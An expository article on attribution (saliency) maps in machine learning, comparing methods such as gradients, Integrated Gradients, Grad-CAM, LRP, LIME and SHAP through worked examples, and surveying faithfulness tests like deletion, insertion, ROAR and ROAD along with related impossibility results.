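# Attribution maps: whether they are faithful to the model and useful to programs as well as people

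## What is an attribution map, and what would make it faithful?

An attribution map scores each part of a machine-learning model's input by how much it contributed to one of the model's outputs. In an image classifier, the parts are pixels or patches, and the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. In a language model, the parts are words or pieces of words. In a hospital risk model, they are entries in the patient's record, such as age or blood pressure. Another name for an attribution map is a "saliency map", though vision scientists also use that term for maps of where people look in a picture.

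Researchers began making attribution maps because neural networks are hard to interpret. A network produces the output "pneumonia" through millions of multiplications, and none of the numbers involved is a reason in the ordinary sense. A person can take in a map at a glance. Because the map is an array of numbers, a program can also use it as input, for example to crop a photograph or outline a tumour. Both uses assume that the scores reflect something real about the model or the world, but what they reflect depends on the method.

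A classifier f takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns one number, usually its raw score for one class. An attribution method takes f and x and returns n numbers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, compare the main methods and conclude that all of them depend on assumptions. To compute a contribution, one has to decide what to compare the input with and what it means for part of the input to be missing.

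### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A model with two inputs is enough to show the difficulty. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used one in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn brain researchers against over-interpreting their classifiers. The inputs could come from two electrodes. The first picks up the brain signal the researcher cares about, mixed with interference from the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat.

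x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

Suppose the signal is +2 in one condition and −2 in the other, equally often, and the noise follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 3. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ is right about 75% of the time, and one that has only x₂ is right half the time. But f = x₁ − x₂ removes the noise and is always right.

If the signal is 2 and the noise is 3, the input is (5, 3) and the output is 2. How much of that 2 is due to x₁, and how much to x₂?

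### How the main methods compute a map

The simplest method measures how fast the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. This is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, and a single backward pass computes it for every pixel. In the worked example, the gradient is (1, −1) for every input. The main weakness of this method is saturation, where a feature matters a great deal but has a gradient near zero because f is locally flat. Gradient maps of photographs also tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, and guided backpropagation produces crisper pictures by blocking negative values during the backward pass. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, which gives (5, −3) in the worked example.

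Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information (a black image is the usual choice), and runs in a straight line to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. With a baseline of (0, 0), the example again gives scores of (5, −3), which add up to the output of 2.

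Class activation maps (CAM) work from inside the network. A convolutional network, the classic kind of image model, slides small filters over a picture and keeps for each filter k a coarse grid Aᵏ of where it responded. The original method needs a network that averages each grid and passes the averages to a linear classifier; the map is the sum of the grids, each multiplied by the classifier's weight for the class in question. Grad-CAM takes the weights from gradients instead, so it works on almost any convolutional network:

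map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where αₖ is the average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions in the grid

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so evidence against the class disappears from the map. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the image, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs. The scores do not add up to the output. Sarpong and Commey also note a known fault in the averaging step, which can produce maps that misrepresent the prediction. A later variant, HiResCAM, omits the averaging. The two-electrode model has no filters, so these methods cannot be applied to it.

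Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and hands it back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant. In the basic rule, each unit j in a layer divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what each one fed into it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₗ xₗwₗⱼ) × Rⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to unit j. For the example this gives 5/2 of the output to x₁ and −3/2 to x₂, or (5, −3) once more. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, pointed out what is odd about this result. The input is the sum of a signal part, (2, 0), and a noise part, (3, 3). The map is therefore the sum of (2, 0) and (3, −3). On the way forward through the model the two 3s cancel, but on the way back nothing cancels them, and they stay in the map as if they were contributions. Kindermans and colleagues trace the noisy look of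 basic LRP maps on real images to this leftover.

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. It replaces one part of the input with a reference value and records the drop in the output:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part i replaced)

Replacing x₁ with zero lowers the output from 2 to −3, a drop of 5. Replacing x₂ with zero raises it from 2 to 5, which counts as a drop of −3. For images, the method slides a grey or black patch across the picture. A related method, RISE, hides many random combinations of regions and gives each pixel the average output over the trials in which that pixel stayed visible.

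LIME also works by masking, but it fits a model to the results. It draws many masks z, in which each part of the input is either present (1) or absent (0), runs f on each masked input x(z), and looks for a simple function g, usually linear with few terms, that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(x(z)) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the weight π(z) counts masks close to the original input more heavily and Ω(g) penalises complexity. The coefficients of g are the map. When absence means zero, the example's output is exactly 5z₁ − 3z₂, so without the penalty LIME returns (5, −3) under any weighting.

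SHAP borrows a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Let v(S) stand for the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Then the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

summed over every set S that leaves i out. This is the average amount by which feature i changes the output as features arrive one at a time, over all possible orders of arrival. There are 2ⁿ sets, so beyond about 20 features programs have to estimate the sum.

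The formula doesn't specify how to compute v(S), and different methods can give different attributions. One option fills in the missing features with values drawn from the data, ignoring how the features are related. In the example the averages are zero, so the answer is again (5, −3). Another option averages the output over cases that share the known values. If only x₁ = 5 is known, the +2 condition is about 90% likely and the expected output is 1.6. If only x₂ = 3 is known, the expected output is zero, and if both are known, it is 2. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives 1.8 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂. Statisticians disagree about which option is better. Sarpong and Commey report that one group recommends the first for nearly every purpose, arguing that the second confuses association with causation, while another prefers the second for risk management because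 the first runs the model on combinations of values that never occur.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, compute attention weights at each layer, which set how much each word draws on every other word and can be read as an attribution map. Attention rollout combines the layers by multiplying together the matrices (A + I)/2, where A holds one layer's attention weights and I, the identity matrix, accounts for the information that bypasses the attention step. Rollout takes very little computation, but it is weak evidence of what the model relied on, since very different attention patterns can lead to nearly the same predictions. Later methods extend LRP to transformers and send the class score back through the whole network, including the attention layers.

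### The baseline decides the answer

Six of these methods agreed on (5, −3) because the model is linear and all six treated zero as the neutral value, so their agreement may be less reassuring than it looks. If the neutral input is (b, b) instead, occlusion replaces each part with b, and gradient times input becomes gradient times the input's difference from that baseline. Both then return (5 − b, b − 3).

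| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | −3 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The model, the input and the total are the same in every row, but depending on the baseline, x₂ gets negative credit, no credit, half the credit or all of it. The model's output doesn't help in choosing a baseline, because it is zero at all four. The baseline (3, 3) is arguably the natural choice, since it is this input with the signal removed. Kindermans and colleagues show that choosing the reference point in an LRP-type method amounts to guessing which part of the input is noise. The noise is easy to see in a two-number example, but in a photograph it has to be estimated from data, and most methods use black, grey or a blur instead.

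Integrated Gradients scales each pixel's score by its distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero, even if the classifier relies on those pixels being black.

Real networks are not linear, and on them the methods disagree even when the baseline is fixed. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two maps of the same prediction was below 0.5.

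### What the model needs and what is informative

In most of these maps x₂ has a score well away from zero. Is that a mistake? Without x₂, the classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to about 75%. But x₂ contains only heartbeat, which carries no information about which condition the person is in. A neuroscientist who concluded from the map that the second electrode sits over the relevant brain region would be wrong.

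Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues called the shared interference a distractor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses an older statistical term, suppressor, for a feature such as x₂, which is unrelated to the target by itself but improves a prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. Suppressors are common in practice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, and age shows up in the map. Lighting and weather can also be suppressors in photographs.

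A classifier can give a suppressor more weight than the real signal. If the second electrode recorded the heartbeat at half strength, the perfect classifier would be x₁ − 2x₂, and a gradient map would rank the second electrode first, although it carries none of the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues constructed a noisier two-channel case in which the first channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second only 0.04. The best linear classifier reached a correlation of 0.92 and gave the second channel twice the weight of the first.

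They also tested the problem on 100 simulated recordings, each with 64 channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The weights of an unregularised classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Standard ways of keeping the weights small or few raised that to 0.76 at best. They propose ignoring the weights and instead computing how each channel varies together with the classifier's output, which they call the activation pattern. Its correlation with the true pattern was at least 0.96. For the two-electrode model, the activation pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first electrode contains the signal.

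This linear model therefore has two defensible maps. The gradient, (1, −1), shows how to extract the signal, and the pattern, (1, 0), shows where the signal is. Kindermans and colleagues found signs that the two also differ in deep networks. For individual neurons in VGG16, an image classifier, a direction learned from the data captured more of the information in the input than the direction of the neuron's weights did.

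Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many popular methods on a general version of the two-feature problem. Most of the methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and both versions of SHAP, give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. Kindermans and colleagues had earlier found the same behaviour in LRP. Pixel flipping, a deletion test that checks a map by removing the parts it ranks highest, also gives the suppressor a non-zero score, so maps that highlight suppressors will pass this test. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues conclude from these results that the methods cannot reliably serve the purposes people have for them, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or discovering new associations, because all of those purposes assume that a high-scoring feature is statistically associated with the target.

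That conclusion is right for claims about the world. A scientist who reads a heatmap as a list of disease markers makes the neuroscientist's error. It is less convincing as an objection to maps of the model, because the model does depend on x₂. The proposed requirement would also give a score of zero to features that are informative only in combination. If a label is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ, neither coin alone is associated with the label, so a method that met the requirement would score both at zero, even though together they determine the label. The electrodes are similar, since x₂ decides the answer once x₁ is known.

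A hiring model that puts weight on applicants' sex may be discriminating, or it may be subtracting the effect of sex from some other measurement so that it does not discriminate. An engineer cannot tell which from the attribution map alone, and deleting the feature could make the model discriminate more.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution map is plausible if it agrees with human expectations, and faithful if it agrees with the process by which the model reached its output. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) defines the terms this way, following a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg drew in 2020.

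Asking experts whether an attribution map looks right does not test whether it is faithful to the model. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier has learned to rely on the hospital's tag in the corner of the film. A faithful map would highlight the tag, and a radiologist would find it absurd. A map that always outlines the lungs, whatever the classifier does, would look sensible but be worthless as an account of the model. Expert review can therefore be worse than no test, because experts will reject the maps that reveal a broken model.

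Zaman and Belinkov compared eight methods on faithfulness and on agreement with human highlighting, using multilingual models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their measure of faithfulness assumed that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. They took English examples and their existing translations from a dataset, matched up the words and correlated the scores. The methods that did best on this measure were not the ones that agreed best with human highlighting. The details of the computation mattered as much as the choice of method. A language model represents each word by a long list of numbers, and gradient times input gives a score for every number in the list. The correlation across languages was 0.72 when Zaman and Belinkov combined each word's scores by treating them as a vector and taking its length, but only 0.06 when they averaged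 them.

Their consistency measure has the advantage of never giving the model an unnatural input. But consistency is a weak sign of faithfulness, because a program that marked the nouns in every sentence without using the model would score very well.

### A definition that can fail

It is hard to check whether a map "agrees with the process by which the model reached its output", because nobody has a readable description of that process to compare the map with. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Guide Labs, gives a stricter definition. There, a map is faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions (specific changes to the input or to the model's internal state) and a stated tolerance ξ, and it must meet two conditions.

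A faithful attribution map must satisfy two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict how much the output will change under each intervention, to within ξ of the observed change. Validity means that the interventions produce inputs or states that the model learned to handle in training. Without validity, the observed change may only show how the model behaves on inputs or states it did not learn to handle.

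A gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes, but people usually want to know what would happen if a feature were removed, and the gradient can be far off unless the network is close to linear over that distance. Occlusion directly measures the effect of removing one feature, but adding its scores can give the wrong effect for removing two. An example is f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), which Sarpong and Commey use for a different purpose. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, so the occlusion map is (1, 1). Adding the scores predicts a drop of 2 when both features are set to zero, but the actual drop is 1. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (½, ½), which is right for removing both features but wrong for removing either one alone. No pair of scores can predict all three removals by addition. More generally, when a model's features interact, no map of additive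 scores is exact for every removal, so the user has to choose which removals the map should get right.

Validity also rules out zeroing an electrode. In the electrode data, x₁ − x₂ is always 2 or −2, but zeroing the first electrode of (5, 3) gives a difference of −3, and zeroing the second gives 5. These impossible inputs do no harm when f is a subtraction that anyone can inspect, but a deep network's response to such inputs is unpredictable. If x₂ stays at 3, the only other possible value of x₁ is 1, and if x₁ stays at 5, the only other possible value of x₂ is 7. Either change moves the output from 2 to −2, so an occlusion map restricted to possible inputs would be (4, 4), giving the suppressor the same importance as the signal.

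Madsen and colleagues designed their own model to satisfy the definition. It is a language model trained to fill in hidden words, so it has seen many inputs with words hidden, and hiding a word is a valid way to measure what that word contributed. Most classifiers have had no such training. For them, replacing part of the input with a black patch or a row of zeros fails the validity condition, and the definition makes no allowance for coming close. The definition therefore favors their model, but the reasoning behind it does not depend on that model. It makes a claim of faithfulness a prediction that can be proved wrong, and it requires whoever makes the claim to specify which changes to the input it covers.

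The maps of the two-electrode model mostly stop conflicting once we specify which change each one describes. The map (5, −3) correctly predicts the effect of replacing either reading with zero, and (2, 0) correctly predicts the effect of replacing either with 3. If the heartbeat itself changes, both readings move together and the output stays the same, so for that question the heartbeat, which is the noise here, should score zero. Each map is faithful only with respect to a question ("what if this reading were different?") and a baseline ("different from what?"), and readers of a heatmap published without them have to guess both.

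Which question is worth asking depends on who will use the answer. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues observe that a regulator, a physician and a developer need different information and that no current method serves all of them. For maps the users are of roughly these kinds:

- A person who has to decide whether to trust a particular output, such as a doctor with a scan or a loan officer with an application. Plausibility has the most influence here, and does the most damage when the map is wrong.
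- An engineer who wants to find out what a model relies on, and perhaps to change it. This use depends most directly on faithfulness.
- A program that takes the map as input for a further job, a downstream task, such as outlining an object or discarding part of an image. It needs the scores to fall in the right places for the job, which need not be the places where the model found its evidence.

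## Does the model's answer change as the map predicts when the input is altered?

If an attribution map is faithful, blanking a part of the input that it ranks high should change the model's output more than blanking a part that it ranks low. The two standard faithfulness tests check this. A deletion test removes parts of the input in the order the map ranks them, and an insertion test adds them in that order to a blank input.

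### The tests by hand

Take a photograph of a dog on a lawn and divide it into four patches: head, body, grass and sky. A classifier gives the whole picture a probability of 0.90 for "dog", and gives a plain grey picture 0.10. An attribution map scores the patches 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. (All these numbers are invented.)

For the deletion test, a program paints the head grey and runs the classifier, which now returns 0.50. It greys out the body as well and gets 0.20, then the grass (0.10) and finally the sky (0.10). If the map is right, the probability should fall early. The usual summary is the area under the curve of these readings, which with equal steps is their average:

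(0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.225

A low area is good. The insertion test starts from the grey picture and restores the patches in the same order. The readings are 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90, which average 0.80. In this test, a high area is good. The table adds two other rankings of the same patches.

| Ranking | Readings during deletion | Deletion area | Readings during insertion | Insertion area |
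|---|---|---|---|---|
| head, body, grass, sky | 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.80 |
| body, head, grass, sky | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30, 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.725 |
| sky, grass, body, head | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.425 |

The reversed ranking does badly on both tests, as it should. Putting the body first rather than the head gives a better deletion area but a worse insertion area. Neither ranking is wrong, because deletion measures what a patch contributes while the rest of the picture is still there, and insertion measures what it contributes when most of the picture is missing. Here a head on a lawn without a body could pass for a sheep, so removing the body does the most damage, although the head is better evidence on its own. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two tests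 also contradict each other in practice.

For text, the usual counterparts are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Suppose a classifier is 95% sure that a film review is negative, and the map picks out the words "dull" and "tedious". Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when those words are removed. If the classifier is then only 35% sure, comprehensiveness is 0.60, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. If the classifier is then 90% sure, sufficiency is 0.05, and lower is better. Papers don't use these names consistently. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses "comprehensiveness" for a test that removes the least important pixels first, which is closer to sufficiency.

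Wu and colleagues also found that the common removal tests could not distinguish some of the leading methods for vision transformers from a random map. They attribute this to the cumulative removal. When the lowest-ranked tenth of an image is removed, the other nine tenths are already gone, so the test never compares removing only the top tenth with removing only the bottom tenth. The test also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

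Their alternative, SaCo, removes each group of pixels separately and compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score also causes the larger drop, SaCo adds the difference between the two scores to a total, and otherwise subtracts it. In the dog picture, greying out one patch at a time lowers the probability by 0.40 (head), 0.50 (body), 0.10 (grass) and 0 (sky). The map orders five of the six pairs correctly, and their score differences add up to 1.7. It misorders the head and body, whose scores differ by 0.3. SaCo then divides the total by the sum of all six differences, which gives (1.7 − 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1.

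### Missing evidence or damage?

All these tests have the validity problem raised by Madsen and colleagues' definition. The score may fall because the grey square hides evidence or because the square itself disrupts the network, and the second effect is large.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of a network's fall in accuracy on altered images comes from its unfamiliarity with such images. They used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to name the object, so unfamiliarity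 accounted for more than four fifths of the original fall.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, they computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then trained five new networks on the altered images and measured their accuracy. They repeated this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, on three datasets. If a map is good, accuracy should fall fast as more pixels are removed, even though the new networks were trained on altered images. They also included two control maps that do not depend on the model, a random ranking and a simple edge detector.

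The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal. They also did no better than the edge detector, and SmoothGrad did not improve on them. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

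Hooker and colleagues noticed that the successful maps tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. Neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so a network can recover a scattered pixel from those around it, but a solid block is much harder to recover. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested this by blurring one of its own maps, which then did about as well on ROAR as Grad-CAM, one of the two leaders. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A good ROAR result may therefore depend as much on a map's texture as on its faithfulness, so these results don't establish that the popular methods are worthless or that the two variants are faithful.

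A more basic problem, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the network the map describes. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on the hospital's tag, and the map correctly highlights the tag. If the width of the film's border also identifies the hospital, a network retrained without tags will learn to use the border. Accuracy will then stay high, so the map will fail the test even though it is correct.

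Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data has the same difficulty. The data have 16 features that share a common noise, and only 4 of them carry the signal. They ranked the 12 signal-free features first, as the worst possible map. Without retraining, removing those features quickly lowered the accuracy of a linear model. With retraining, accuracy held until removal reached the 4 informative features. They took this as a success for ROAR. But the 12 features are suppressors, like the second electrode in the worked example, so the original model did depend on them. ROAR correctly showed where the information is, but faithfulness concerns what the model depends on, which the test without retraining correctly showed.

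### Filling the holes more carefully

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another fault in ROAR: the shape of the blanked area can reveal the answer. For example, the task might be to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so the program blanks the left side of some images and the right side of others. The retrained network can then use the position of the blank area to answer, so its accuracy stays high and the test rates a good map as a bad one. This may also explain how real maps could do worse than random ones, since randomly blanked areas have no shape to learn from.

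They made the argument precise with information theory. Let C be the class, M the mask (the set of removed pixels) and x′ the image after the holes are filled. I(x′; C), the information that x′ holds about the class, limits how accurate a retrained network can be. It splits into

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information about the class that the mask's shape reveals. The third offsets the second if the mask is hard to work out from the filled image. When a program fills every hole with the same special colour, the mask can be read directly from the image, so the third term is zero and the second term counts in full.

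To make the holes hard to find, Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. With this filling, the ranking of methods hardly depended on whether they retrained the network or on whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first, a choice that had reversed rankings before. They therefore dropped retraining, which cut computation by up to 99%. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), thus examines the original network rather than a retrained one. The altered images are less unfamiliar to the network than before, but a dog with a smooth patch in the middle is still not a natural image. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* also found the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD.

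*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model on inputs with random parts masked, so that the masked inputs used in the test resemble ones it has been trained on. Because the masks are random, their shapes carry no information about the class. To check the test itself, the paper took one attribution method and degraded its maps step by step with random changes, so the correct ranking of the resulting versions was known in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did on images, time series and text. Checking a test against a known answer is better than arguing about which test is more sensible. Still, the fine-tuned model differs slightly from the original, and random damage to a map is easier to detect than a map that is plausible but wrong.

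With language models, it is possible to avoid having a second model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applied such fine-tuning to RoBERTa, which had already learned to fill in hidden words, and treated the fine-tuned model as the one to use. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and in a statistical check, masked inputs were no longer unusual for the model. The decision to fine-tune has to come before deployment, so this does not help someone who has to examine a finished model.

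Nielsen and colleagues add a faint copy of the map to the image, rather than making holes in it, and measure how far accuracy falls. The plain gradient came out best, as they had expected. But the gradient is by definition the direction in which small changes have the most effect, so this result was nearly guaranteed.

### What researchers use in 2026

Each of these corrections addressed a real objection, but none has replaced the original tests. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) is typical of applied work. To show that its classifier relies on the signing hand, it evaluates Grad-CAM maps using plain deletion and insertion curves and a randomisation test, which checks that the map changes when random numbers replace the model's weights. Papers that propose new attribution methods also report the areas under the deletion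 and insertion curves first. ROAD, when reported, is usually an additional check.

Part of the reason is surely that plain deletion needs no training, works on any model that accepts an image, and gives numbers that can be set beside those of earlier papers. The numbers are strictly comparable only if both papers used the same filling and step size.

### Maps built to score well

Once the field agreed on a score, it was natural to look for the map that maximises it. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, treat attribution openly as a search for the best order. They cut the image into n regions. If G(X) is the model's output when only the regions in X are visible, and U is the whole image, they look for sets with a high value of

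F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U without X)

The first term is high if the regions in X are enough for the prediction, and the rest is high if the prediction gets worse without them. The standard greedy method tries every region, keeps the best, tries each remaining region alongside it, and so on. For 64 regions, that takes 2,080 trials. In each phase, PhaseWin scans all the remaining regions once, accepts the best, sets aside those with much smaller gains, and closely compares only the promising ones before the next scan. The number of trials grows in proportion to the number of regions rather than its square, with only a small loss in the test scores.

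Earlier papers justified greedy search with a classical result that guarantees a nearly optimal answer when each added item brings diminishing returns. Gu and colleagues proved that this guarantee does not apply here. F(X) and F(U without X) always add up to 2G(U), so if adding regions brought diminishing returns, it would also have to bring increasing returns. Both can hold only if every region contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, in which case no search is needed.

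Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, present a related method, TRACE, that searches for the best set of exactly k regions instead of ranking them all. It draws random sets, keeps the best, and makes the regions in them more likely to be drawn in the next round. In one example, starting the ranking from a set found this way raised the insertion area from 0.772 to 0.889. The researchers also applied TRACE to two models that answer questions about pictures and sometimes report objects that are not there. A single mask corrected the answer in 94.44% of cases for one model and 96.00% for the other. This is useful if the aim is to change the answer, but it is weaker evidence about why the model went wrong, because a search over very many masks may find one that changes the answer for some other reason.

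Searching takes many runs of the model for each image. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, instead train a second network, AHA, to produce high-scoring maps in one pass. The obstacle is that sorting pixels is an all-or-nothing operation, so a small change in the map usually leaves the order, and therefore the score, exactly as it was. Training needs a gradient to follow. They replace the sorted order with a soft version in which each region is partly first, partly second and so on, which makes the deletion and insertion areas change smoothly. These are their results for a vision transformer on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaged over black, grey and blurred fillings:

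| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| MDA (optimises the test scores for each image) | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
| TIS (removes subsets of patches) | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three further training steps on the image | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

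The last row shows that greying, blackening or blurring regions in AHA's order makes this network's output fall fast. This doesn't establish that the map has found what the network relies on in ordinary pictures. A good deletion score is some evidence for the idea behind a map if that idea is independent of the score, such as following the gradient. But a map made by maximising the score would score well anyway, and some of that score may come from quirks in how the network reacts to altered regions.

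Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels could lead to maps that exploit weaknesses of the network's architecture, so they rank larger regions on a grid, vary its size and position at random, and penalise isolated peaks. They report that AHA also did well on ROAD and on a test of outlining objects. These precautions are sensible, though ROAD is itself a removal test. AHA was not trained on two of their other measures, which dim the image according to the map and record how the output changes. On these measures, TIS beat even the refined version of AHA for the network in the table, but the results for a second network were mixed.

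A sharp outline in one of AHA's maps does not necessarily mean that the classifier under study uses that edge. AHA is built on DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network, and the outline may well come from DINOv3's knowledge of where objects end.

A better test for a map of this kind is one that its makers did not optimise it for. The easiest way to create such a test is to change the filling, for example by training with grey and testing with realistic infilling. Even an exhaustive search would not find a single best order, because the best order for deletion and the best order for insertion can differ, as the dog picture shows.

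### Faithful or stable?

With models that outline objects, unlike classifiers, one can ask whether the evidence for a region lies inside it. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for such models, built from two standard image collections and three networks. The benchmark blanks the top-ranked 20% of pixels inside the target object and records the relative drop in the model's average confidence within that object. It then does the same with the top-ranked 20% of pixels outside the object. A large drop from blanking inside is good, and any sizeable change from blanking outside counts as leakage. The benchmark also measures stability, which is how closely the map correlates with itself after slight noise, blur, a flip or a change of brightness or contrast.

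Maps made by intervention, which mask one grid cell at a time and record the drop, had the largest effect inside the object and the smallest outside, but they were also the least stable. A gradient map was the most stable and the fastest, but less faithful by this measure. Combining the two gave results in between. The mixture beat the gradient map on deletion in all 17 runs but took much longer. The order changed again on insertion, where the broadest and least selective map scored best. Papers on such models had mostly judged the maps by looking at the heatmaps, which doesn't reveal any of these differences.

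The intervention map has a built-in advantage, because both the map and the test rely on masking parts of the image. The plain gradient had the same kind of advantage in the test by Nielsen and colleagues. Stability alone also doesn't make a map good, since a map that always marked the centre would be perfectly stable under all of these changes. But the trade-off between faithfulness and stability still matters to an engineer who acts on a map. The map needs to mark the same regions in two nearly identical pictures, and the most faithful maps in this benchmark were the least consistent.

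Stability can also mean agreement between models. Suppose two features are near-copies, such as height in centimetres and height in inches with small measurement errors. Two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying more on the first feature and the other on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that in such cases no ranking can be faithful to each model, the same for all of them, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. One option is to average over many models and accept ties between interchangeable features, but the result describes the data better than it describes any one model.

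### What a complete and linear map cannot guarantee

A deletion test evaluates one map at a time. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what whole families of methods can guarantee. Its theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the baseline output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

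A loan model with one feature shows the idea. An applicant has a credit score of 600, and the baseline is 500. Two models both return 0.3 at 500 and 0.5 at 600. Model A rises steadily and keeps rising above 600. Model B rises to 0.6 at 580 and falls from there on. Completeness forces the same attribution for both:

0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2

Yet a higher credit score would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, and nobody can tell from the 0.2 which model is in use. Linearity extends the example to many features, because a model can add such a function of one feature to any function of the others.

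The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary within some interval around its current value, and part of the baseline lies outside the interval the user is asking about. A black image used as the baseline usually meets this condition. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any given way near the input and consist of two straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

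Now suppose that a user looks at the attribution and decides between two hypotheses about the model near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Let sensitivity and specificity be the chances of deciding correctly when the one or the other is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The conclusion is that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

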